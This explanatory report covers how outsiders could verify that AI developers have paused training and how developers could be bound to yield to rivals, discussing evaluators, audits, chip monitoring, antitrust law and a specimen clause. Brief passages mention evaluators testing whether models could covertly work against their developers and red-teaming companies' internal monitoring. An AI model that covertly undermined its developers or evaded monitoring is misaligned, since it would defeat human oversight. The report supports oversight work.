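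## How can outsiders check that a developer has stopped?

Outsiders can see that a developer hasn't released a model, but they usually can't see whether it has stopped using the model internally or training the next one. To find out, someone has to work inside the company, measure what its computers are doing, or hear from its staff. Since October 2026 a few outside examiners have worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI. This approach is the most promising of the three so far, although the examiners' agreements leave large gaps.

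### What shows from outside

Outsiders notice that a developer has held back a release only if they were expecting one. They notice sooner if a developer withdraws a model, because customers lose access at once. Neither event shows what the developer is doing with the model internally.

METR's report on Anthropic's research, published on 5 November 2026, described three models the company had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training the first in July, the second in August or September, and the third in September or October. A rival that relied on METR's report would have learned of the first model more than three months late, which could be longer than the leading developer's entire lead.

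Public releases can also hide a change in a developer's pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that one could argue from the public models alone that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old speed. Including the internal models raised the estimate of the company's speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

| What the developer claims | What outsiders can see | What would settle it |
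|---|---|---|
| It is withholding a model | Customers can't use it | Little more, unless someone has private access |
| It has stopped using the model internally | Nothing | Logs of who runs the model, and for what |
| It hasn't started a training run | At most, that its data centres are busy | Records of the jobs on its large clusters |
| It hasn't moved the work to a smaller model | Nothing | Research plans, and the staff and computing power behind each project |

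### The delay nobody could see

Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run from November to January belongs in the third row. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic's documents are the only source for both the plan and the delay, and that the company alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough to begin. Without the original schedule, an outsider can't tell a run that Anthropic postponed for safety from one that was late anyway, for instance because chips had not arrived.

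Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues during the delay. Developers use small experiments to design large runs, so Anthropic could start in January with a better plan than it had in November and recover some of the lost time. That wouldn't break any promise, but a rival would be wrong to assume that Anthropic had made no progress in those six weeks.

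Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model in capability research is just as hard to check. The company exempts alignment, security and safety work, and Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides which research is exempt. Amodei's essay suggests that an evaluator could judge whether research qualifies. But according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic has not said that anyone logs which jobs use the new model or will publish the log.

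### What the share prospectus proves

In the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it had delayed pretraining its new frontier model by over a month. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company gave the theft of model weights and intellectual property as the reason, and listed the delay among the risks to its business.

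The filing is better evidence than a blog post because, under American securities law, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company over a materially false statement in its registration documents without having to show that it meant to deceive them. Anthropic had little to gain by inventing a delay and a good deal to lose. The filing therefore makes it very likely that the company had decided by late October to delay for more than a month, which counts against the suspicion that it made up the delay for its November essay.

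The filing doesn't show when the run would otherwise have started. In the wording that Tech Trenches and NDTV report, Anthropic gave investors no dates, so readers can't be sure that the October and November statements describe the same delay, though they probably do. The filing also doesn't show that safety was the only reason for the delay. Companies tend to list every risk they can think of, because a warning protects them if investors later complain.

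Most importantly, the filing can't show that Anthropic kept to the delay afterwards. Investors sue when they lose money, and they would be unlikely to lose any if Anthropic quietly started training early. The law therefore does much more to deter a company from inventing a pause than from secretly ending one. Anthropic didn't promise investors much restraint in any case. By thezvi's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company committed to embedded evaluators on its own but would take the other steps to slow down only if the whole industry did.

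California's 2025 statute applies more directly because it prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, whether or not investors lose money. But the state would still need evidence that a training run had begun, so enforcement would depend on who has access to the developer's internal operations.

### Embedded evaluators

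Embedded evaluators examine a developer from inside, with nearly the same access as an employee. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators and called them the key step for verifying any promise about pace. OpenAI promised to adopt them too.

The two companies have since agreed to different terms. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they can't access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly object to these without revealing what Anthropic removed.

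METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Evaluators in the middle tier may publish without permission but see less than METR does. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, examine narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

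OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table follows the account by thezvi.

| Evaluator | Subject at OpenAI | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, and no publishing what employees say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can confirm it independently |
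| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, with a broader second assessment not yet settled |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publishing results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

thezvi objects that none of these assessments covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The evaluators also have no access to the company's internal Slack messages. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, recalled that outside auditors had to negotiate for small improvements in access after Altman had promised them far more. OpenAI describes the current arrangement as a first phase.

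METR's team at Anthropic is therefore better placed to check a pause than anyone at OpenAI. It arrived before the November date passed, so it could in principle have seen the original schedule and asked engineers why it changed. If someone started a large run early, colleagues would probably mention it within days. But METR listed no such check among its publications up to early November. That year it mostly reviewed risk reports, tested models before release, and tried to defeat the companies' internal monitoring systems.

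Outsiders would also have to wait for METR to publish. Its study of Anthropic's speed, which was separate from the embedded team, ran from 12 August to 29 October and came out a week later. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like.

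A check on a pause could be faster and need fewer redactions. Each week, an evaluator could publish a sentence stating that no training run above an agreed size had started. The statement would reveal nothing about the developer's methods, and its absence would be a warning. A developer could still evade the check by using a cloud provider the evaluator doesn't know about or by dividing a large run into several small ones. It could also end the evaluator's access, though that would be obvious.

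### Outside audits

An auditor periodically visits a company and compares what it did with what it had committed to do. Illinois's SB 315 and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed in September 2026, both provide for outside audits. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI described its part of the accord as agreeing to "independent assessments of our safety controls".

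An audit could establish after the fact that a company had started a run before meeting its own security criteria, but probably too late to help a rival that was deciding each month whether to stay paused. An audit's usefulness also depends on what the auditor can examine. РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки* reports that the accord gives no clear instructions on how to carry out the reviews, and that more than 200 scientists and researchers have signed an open letter demanding full independence, broad access and protection from retaliation for evaluators.

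A company can narrow an audit by choosing which document the auditor checks it against. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for the California statute that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and fears that companies will submit one document to satisfy the law and use another to make their real decisions. A pause that a chief executive announces in an essay might not be in either document, so an auditor might not check it.

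Amodei's proposed legislation would partly fix this. Mathur reports that companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before training or internal deployment, and that regulators could block either. Each assessment would leave a dated record, so an inspector who found a training run without one would know that the company had broken the law.

### Watching the computers

Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to hide and use a lot of electricity. Satellite images and power records can show that a data centre exists and roughly how busy it is, but not what it is doing. During its summer pause, OpenAI moved its computing power to other work, so its electricity use might hardly have changed.

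To identify what work chips are doing, inspectors need information from the chips. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory. The developer would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors could later check that the records account for the snapshots. Inspectors would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly build up a large supply.

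Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. If they pick chips at random, the chance of finding at least one from a forbidden run is:

1 − (1 − share of chips in the run)^(number of chips inspected)

Suppose Alder has 100,000 chips and secretly uses 5,000 of them for a run it has promised not to start. Inspectors who check 60 chips have a 95% chance of catching the run. If the run uses only 500 chips, the chance drops to 26%, and if it takes place in a data centre missing from the inspectors' list, the chance is zero.

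*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent methods states could use to check each other's large-scale AI work. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A state that wanted to cheat would have to defeat every method in use. But much of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't been seriously tested against attack, so a company that wanted to prove a pause in January 2027 could not count on it.

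Chip monitoring would also miss progress that doesn't depend on large training runs. Infobae reports that METR was confident that Anthropic's recent acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, and very tentatively attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in research. A developer could obey a ban on large runs while using its AI systems to find ways to make the next run far more efficient.

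### Staff who speak up

Employees know things that satellites can't detect, and they can reveal them within hours. Suppose 200 people know that Alder has restarted training, and each independently has a 1% chance of telling someone outside in a given month. The chance that at least one of them does so that month is 87%. If only 20 people know, it is 18%. Anthropic's new restricted clusters protect its models from theft, but they may also reduce the number of people who would notice if it broke a promise.

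In practice, employees' decisions aren't independent, because they all fear the same employer. California's statute protects staff who work on the most serious safety risks if they report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Starting a training run six weeks earlier than promised might not qualify as either. The protection covers reports to the authorities and to certain people within the company, so a rival might never hear of a report.

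The three researchers OpenAI fired had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said, in substance, that they had shared information improperly during an outside collaboration. Justified or not, the dismissals may discourage others from talking to evaluators, thezvi argues. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, but these would help only if employees believed nobody would trace their answers back to them.

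### Do monitors need the power to punish?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that embedded evaluators will change little without a government behind them. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the state requires it and can impose heavy fines. He expects evaluators who earn a fraction of what the people working beside them earn to eventually apply for jobs at the company they examine. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

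Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its work, though they have given it access and tokens to run their models. Two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, while Amodei was calling for a slowdown, METR published its finding that the company's progress had doubled in speed. That suggests some independence, though investors may have welcomed the news.

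The negotiations over publication support Karpf's view more. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports, citing sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Amodei had previously said that evaluators should publish their key findings free of editorial control, and OpenAI had endorsed their editorial independence. Anthropic disputes that the report describes all its discussions, and OpenAI denies seeking approval over the full text of reports. The terms Anthropic eventually gave METR were much better, but Anthropic chose them and could withdraw them.

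Monitoring can also work without punishment. A developer that would gladly stop if its rival did needs to learn quickly and reliably that the rival has stopped, which is why the detection lag matters so much in Fudenberg and Koh's model. An evaluator with no power over either company can provide that information. This doesn't help with a developer that would keep racing whatever its rival did, and it depends on the evaluator being willing to report bad news. Karpf's worry about pay and future jobs therefore applies even if nobody expects the evaluator to punish anyone. Amodei himself now wants a law to require embedded evaluators, and writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution."

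### What a rival would need to know

The public mainly needs to know whether a dangerous system is in use. A rival deciding whether to slow down also needs to know how quickly the developer could start again, and how soon the rival would find out. Suppose Alder pauses and Birch pauses in response, knowing it would need a month to restart training. If Alder secretly resumed and Birch found out three months later, Alder would gain four months. If an evaluator told Birch within a week, Alder would gain about five weeks, which Birch might be willing to risk.

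Birch would also want to know how capable Alder's unreleased models are. Alder might have stopped pretraining only after finishing three stronger models that it was using for research. Birch could then reasonably conclude that Alder was keeping its lead during the pause, and continue its own development.

This is the information that developers most want to protect. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic keeps its model architecture from METR's team by default because evaluators may also work for other companies. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster. The concern about a roadmap is hard to dismiss,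 since a developer that slows down for safety would defeat its purpose by helping a careless competitor speed up. But it is also convenient for Anthropic, and outsiders can't judge it without seeing what the company removed.

A developer may also have less respectable reasons for withholding information, since full disclosure could reveal that its lead is smaller than investors think or that it paused because its latest run had failed. Competitors that exchange detailed production plans could also violate antitrust law.

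An evaluator that both Anthropic and OpenAI trust could tell each company only whether the other had started a run above an agreed size. METR already works with both and could fill this role. The companies have made this harder, though. The Indian Express reports that they have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Anthropic's embedded METR team also can't share its work with METR colleagues on other projects. Separate teams could still exchange a yes-or-no answer about whether a run had started, but Anthropic and OpenAI would first have to agree on what counts as a run and how much smaller-scale research a company can do while it claims to have stopped.

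## What could bind a developer to yield later?

A developer can arrange to lose something if it breaks a promise to yield, or it can let someone else decide when the promise applies. OpenAI and Anthropic have done a little of both, but no outsider can yet make either company yield to a rival. A law that let the government block training would bind them most firmly. Competition law may prevent developers from making binding promises to each other.

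### Why the promise is hard to keep

A developer gives up almost nothing when it first promises to yield. OpenAI made such a promise in its 2018 Charter, when it had no commercial product to withdraw and AGI seemed remote. A developer is most tempted to break the promise once it applies, because by then it has a very capable system and investors who expect it to make money.

Suppose Alder expects to earn $20 billion more by going first than by yielding. If it cares only about money, a penalty will deter it only if:

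chance of getting caught × penalty > gain from going first

If Alder has an 80% chance of getting caught, the penalty has to exceed $25 billion. Few companies lose that much from a damaged reputation. If the first deployer gains a decisive advantage, even the largest penalty may not be enough, because courts could be unable to enforce it.

A developer that decides for itself whether the condition for yielding has been met rarely has to break its promise openly. Alder could estimate its risk at 20% instead of 30%, or decide that Birch isn't careful enough to deserve the lead, and outsiders could hardly tell whether it was being honest. If this cut the chance of getting caught to 10%, the penalty would have to exceed $200 billion to deter it.

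### What makes a signal costly

In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner describe costly signals, which are statements or actions that cost the sender something if it fails to follow through. They distinguish four kinds:

- **Tying hands** means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a pledge to test every model before release.
- **Sunk costs** are costs the sender pays at the start and can't recover, such as the price of building a testing facility.
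- **Installment costs** fall due in the future, as when a company agrees to years of inspections at its data centres.
- **Reducible costs** also come at the start, but the sender can earn them back. Research that makes models easier to understand might later improve a company's products.

Anthropic had an early version of Claude working in 2022 but didn't release it until March 2023, after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. Imbrie and colleagues count this delay as an installment cost, because Anthropic gave up future revenue to avoid encouraging a race.

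A rival can judge such signals the way a developer judges a test result. Suppose Birch thinks there is an 8% chance that Alder would really stop under the right conditions. If 90% of sincere developers and 80% of insincere ones would publish a pledge, a pledge raises Birch's estimate only to 8.9%. If 50% of sincere developers but only 10% of insincere ones would hold back a finished product for months, holding one back raises the estimate from 8% to 30%.

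In Fudenberg and Koh's main example, where detection takes two years on average, a race is certain if trust is below about 9%, and stopping first can be worthwhile if trust is above 17%. Two developers that had both held back products might therefore be able to stop, but two that had only published pledges would not.

But holding back a product shows only what a developer was willing to give up at the time. Anthropic was a small company in 2022, and nobody knew how much money a chatbot would make. It now has public shareholders and far more to lose. A developer that wants others to rely on its future conduct needs a constraint that will still hold when the stakes are higher.

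### Five ways to bind a developer

| Device | Who decides | What a breach costs | How it could be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published trigger with an outside judge | The judge | Reputation, and perhaps a lawsuit over misleading statements | The developer rewrites its policy or dismisses the judge |
| Board, trust or foundation | Directors or trustees | Executives who disobey can lose their jobs | Shareholders or staff force out the overseers or weaken their powers |
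| Contract with a rival | The two companies, then a court | Damages, or a share of profits | The companies cancel it, or a court finds it unlawful |
| Agreement made before deployment | A judge or formula that the parties chose in advance | Any money or computing power the developer has deposited | The parties renegotiate once they know who is ahead |
| Statute | An agency or a court | Fines and court orders | Lawmakers repeal it, or officials don't enforce it |

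An outside judge would keep the developer from deciding for itself whether its promise applies. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, but neither company is known to have given it the power to order a stop.

Critics would question any judge's independence. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded one of METR's funders, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. It also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A judge that depends on the developer for that much income would find it hard to order the developer to stop.

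How easily the developer can change the rules matters at least as much. Anthropic, for example, has changed its Responsible Scaling Policy. A promise would be much harder to escape if the developer had to give a year's notice of any change, because developers' current leads are shorter than a year.

A board can act faster than an outside judge and already has legal authority over the company. OpenAI's nonprofit can halt a release through its safety committee. Anthropic's oversight trust, as the company described it in 2023, would eventually elect a majority of the directors. It could then replace directors who refused to stop, but it doesn't run the company, and a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent.

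Both companies are public benefit corporations, so their directors have to weigh shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit. This gives directors a better defence if shareholders object to a stop, though the law firm Holland & Knight still lists directors' duties to shareholders among the legal risks in *AI Pacing Agreements*. Directors would find it easier to justify shelving a dangerous product than giving staff and computers to a competitor. They may also be unable to use their legal power if nearly all the staff threaten to leave, as happened at OpenAI in 2023.

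### Sharing the winner's profits

Developers could also make losing less painful. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, in which AI companies promise to donate a large share of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added this promise to the race model by Armstrong and colleagues.

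Besides enmity, or how much a team minds losing to a rival, their version has donation enmity, which uses the same scale from 0 to 1 for money that goes to good causes. A windfall clause replaces a team's enmity with:

effective enmity = enmity × (1 − share pledged) ÷ (1 − share pledged × donation enmity)

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the effective enmity, capped at 1. In the table, the leader is 0.25 ahead, enmity is 1, and donation enmity is 0.4. A team that won safely and kept all the profits would get a payoff of 1.

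| Share of profits pledged | Risk of disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Loser's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Half | 60% | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Five-sixths | 0% | 0.67 | 0.50 |

With these numbers, the leader does better by promising to give away most of its profits, because it no longer has to take risks to stay ahead. Bova and colleagues find that firms benefit from signing such a clause in a wide range of cases, and benefit most when the race is most dangerous. If no clear leader has emerged, the firms can often find a clause that removes the risk and leaves all of them better off. Firms that later learn each other's capabilities rarely want to withdraw. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so that no firm gives up its profits while the others free-ride.

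The clause works only if the firms care about the causes that receive the money. If donation enmity were 1, a pledge of any size would leave the risk at 75%, because the losers would see the donations as worthless. The model also assumes that the winner pays. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that a company with windfall profits might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

No developer in the model yields, either. The clause makes the leader more careful, and a real developer would lose less by yielding because the clause would reduce the premium for going first. If it cut Alder's premium from 5 points to 2, the threshold for yielding in the shared-risk case would drop from 20.8% to 17.8%.

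A contract could more directly compensate the developer that yields by giving it a share of its rival's profits. Some developers already have a stake in a rival. Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns part of Anthropic, so it would recover some of its losses if Google yielded to Anthropic. But a new contract of this kind could easily be illegal. In *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990), one company that taught bar exam courses had left the Georgia market to another in return for a share of the other's revenue. The US Supreme Court held that the agreement was unlawful on its face.

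### Agreeing before anyone is close

Developers may agree on terms more readily while they don't know who will be ahead. A company that could end up either ahead or behind has reason to want fair treatment for both sides. Developers could settle in advance how many engineers and chips the company that yields would lend, who would pay for them and who would decide when to start. OpenAI left these terms to case-by-case agreements, so it would have to negotiate them when its rival was already close to AGI.

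An early agreement could also require Alder to deposit money, or control of some of its data centres, with a third party. If Alder broke its promise, the judge could order the third party to hand over the deposit within days. A lawsuit might take years, while the lead at stake might last five months. The deposit would have to be very large to outweigh the gain from going first, though giving up control of data centres would also make the promise harder for Alder to break.

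Whether an agreement to yield will hold depends partly on who benefits from it. If Alder promises Birch that it will yield, Birch has a strong reason to enforce the promise, even if Birch is careless. If the two companies promise each other to stop, both may later prefer to resume, and they can agree to cancel the contract unless someone else has the right to enforce it.

### Could anyone sue on the stop-and-assist clause?

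OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause does poorly on all these tests. OpenAI decides whether the trigger has been met, a breach would mainly damage its reputation, and the Charter doesn't name any outsider who must consent to changes. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, considers the worry that OpenAI might change the clause's criteria and replies that the Charter doesn't set any.

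A rival such as Anthropic would probably struggle in court to enforce the OpenAI Charter's promise of assistance. The Charter is a public statement, and Anthropic has no contract requiring OpenAI to help it. Anthropic would have to show something like reasonable reliance on the promise, for example that it had turned down other help because it expected OpenAI's.

Shareholders are even less likely to sue. Under Delaware law, holders of at least 2% of an unlisted public benefit corporation can sue its directors for failing to weigh the public benefit. But Microsoft, which owns roughly 27% of OpenAI according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, would hardly sue to make OpenAI help a competitor.

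The attorneys general of California and Delaware have the best claim to make OpenAI yield, since they supervise its charitable purpose. They could argue that racing a careful rival violates that purpose. But they would have to persuade a court that the rival was "value-aligned" and close to AGI, and OpenAI could dispute both.

But if OpenAI honoured the clause, the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private companies could try to sue it under competition law.

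### When pausing together breaks the law

The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies "in restraint of trade". American courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements under a test called the rule of reason. But they usually condemn an agreement without hearing any justification if it fixes prices, divides markets or limits output. An agreement between developers to withhold their models looks like an agreement to limit output.

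Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed such an arrangement in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). When a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and on similar models. Other developers hear about the failure and pause their own similar work. They all investigate, add protections and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett considered four versions, and Felstead assesses how each might fare under American law.

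| Version | How it works | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract to pause when any of them fails the tests | Considerable, because a court may treat it as a plain limit on output |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer signs separately with the same auditor, who tells all of them when to pause | Uncertain, though objective tests by an independent auditor would help the defence |
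| Pausing requirement | A law or regulator orders the pause | None under competition law |

OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause falls between the first two versions. If OpenAI only stopped competing, it would be acting alone. But it can't assist a rival without the rival's consent, and Felstead thinks the resulting agreement might be an unlawful restriction of output. Yielding by agreement may be harder to defend than a joint pause because it removes a competitor from the frontier.

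Assisting a competitor could also count as a merger. American merger law covers purchases of assets as well as whole companies, so a transfer of research and data centres might qualify. After Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, and licensed its technology, Britain's competition authority decided in 2024 that it could review the deal as a merger, then cleared it. A review like this could take months, which may be longer than the lead a developer is trying to use.

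### Possible exemptions

Felstead considers several ways to reduce the antitrust risk of cooperation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that joint research is judged under the more lenient rule of reason, and it limits liability to actual rather than triple damages for companies that notify the authorities. The Act probably covers shared safety tests but excludes agreements that restrict output. He suggests an exception for pauses that respond to specific dangers and are temporary, transparent and open to review.

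Congress could instead copy a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats. A draft by the Law Reform Institute would exempt the exchange of "information or assistance" that companies provide to reduce risks from frontier models. The exemption might protect a developer that assists a rival, but it is much less clear that it would protect an agreement to stop competing.

Companies can also ask the Justice Department what it thinks of a plan. The department may say that it doesn't currently intend to sue, that it would sue, or that it won't state its intentions. Even a favourable answer doesn't bind the department later or stop private companies from suing. The Defense Production Act also gives companies a defence if they act under a voluntary agreement that the president has approved, but the president would have to be willing to approve a slowdown.

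American officials have offered more opinions than rules. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. In February 2026 they asked the public for advice on a replacement, but they had not issued one by July, AI Central reports.

That September, Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson then said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies seeking both regulation and an antitrust exemption. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to discuss safety. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by early October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to cover a coordinated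 slowdown.

The Justice Department has been more welcoming. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, and that the department was considering new guidance. The article warns that the existing cybersecurity policy covers technical information about threats but may not cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases, which a developer would need protected in order to yield by agreement.

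Lawyers disagree about whether courts would allow a safety pause. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output and is lawful. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge replies that competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its purpose. In his view, developers should have presented their plan as joint work on safety protocols, with slower releases as a side effect. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports both views.

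According to the article, the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to cut emissions further than the law required. The Commission isn't known to have ruled on an AI pause, but the carmakers' case suggests that developers should agree only on minimum protections and leave each company free to do more.

### Promising alone

A developer can avoid most of this trouble by promising to yield without asking its rivals for anything. The Sherman Act's ban on restraints of trade requires an agreement, and Felstead notes that courts don't treat companies as having agreed just because they respond to each other's behaviour. The developer still has to be careful what it says publicly. In 2006 the FTC settled with Valassis, an advertising company whose chief executive had used a call with analysts to propose ending a price war. A chief executive who publicly offered to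 stop if a named rival stopped might face a similar complaint.

A promise that only one developer makes has limited influence on its rival. The rival has promised nothing in return, so it can catch up while the developer is stopped. The developer can also withdraw the promise whenever its own rules allow, and the rival knows this. The promise is most useful when the developer wants a safer rival to go first and least useful when it wants both companies to slow down.

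### A power to block training

A law can require every developer to stop under the same conditions without any agreement between them. In June 2026 Amodei proposed that the American government be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail mandatory safety tests (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). In November he extended his proposal to cover training and internal use.

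Under Dario Amodei's plan, a qualified agency would set capability thresholds and the protections required at each one. The agency could block a model that lacked the protections required for its capabilities, even if the model posed no imminent danger, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). The agency would have to follow a defined administrative process, to prevent secret or arbitrary decisions.

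Such a law could make a developer yield without anyone comparing two companies. If Alder's system failed and Birch's passed, Birch would go first. If both systems had the same fault and the tests caught it, the agency would stop both, which Alder couldn't bring about just by yielding.

The government could instead go through the courts to halt development, internal deployment or external use, as in ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). Judges would make the power harder to abuse, but they might be too slow if a system were already helping to build its successor. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises a weaker framework in which government evaluators can't block a model and developers may release it if the evaluators miss a deadline. A developer could then go ahead just because the agency had too few staff to finish on time.

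Lifland supports a power to block training but expects disputes over when to use it, because nobody can yet measure the risks well. He would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. Others object that heavy regulation would protect established companies from new ones, or that it wouldn't go far enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

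An American law also can't stop a foreign developer. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei wants tighter export controls on chips to preserve the American lead and give companies time to be careful.

Congress is unlikely to act quickly. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and could pass a bill, but the White House may resist it (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

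In the meantime, existing liability law gives a developer some reason to yield. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei says companies should remain responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with new safety laws. If a developer deployed a system after the judge it had chosen told it to stop, an injured person could cite that as evidence of carelessness. But the case would come only after the harm, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

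### A specimen yielding clause

The following clause is an illustration for the invented company Alder. It would be a public promise that Alder makes alone.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Alder will yield if its newest system's risk of catastrophe is still above the threshold for yielding after 60 days of repairs. The premium for going first is fixed at 5 percentage points. |
| Judge | Three named evaluators estimate Alder's risk and its closest rival's, and decide by majority. Alder does not pay them and cannot dismiss them during their three-year terms. It keeps the system out of use until they decide. |
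| Action | Within two days of the decision, Alder stops training the system and confirms that it will neither sell it nor use it in capability research. Alder may still study the system's faults, and it publishes the test that exposed them. |
| Proof | Each week, an embedded evaluator publishes a statement on whether Alder has started a training run above an agreed size or used the system in capability research. |
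| Release | Alder may resume when the judges find that its risk has fallen below the threshold, using tests that played no part in the repairs. Alder must give a year's notice of any change to this clause, and no change applies to a system already in training. |

The clause doesn't require Alder to assist Birch, so Alder needs no agreement with Birch. If the judges are slow, the system stays out of use, which removes the loophole that the Institute for Security and Technology criticises. Alder could strengthen the clause by placing a deposit with a third party.

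The weakest part is the judges' estimate of Birch's risk. Birch hasn't signed anything and can refuse to let them in, so the clause would need a rule for that case. One possible rule is to assume that an unexamined rival is as dangerous as Alder. With the figures used earlier (an 80% chance that Birch deploys and a 2% risk if nobody does), Alder would then have to yield whenever its own risk was above 27%. If Alder's risk were 30% and Birch's were really 40%, Birch could go first by refusing to let the judges in.

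The judges could instead assume that an unexamined rival has a 40% risk. If Birch were safer than that, it would have a good reason to let the judges examine its system, because Alder would yield only if they found that Birch's risk was low enough. But if Birch still refused, the threshold would be 37.4%, so the clause would let Alder deploy a system with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe.
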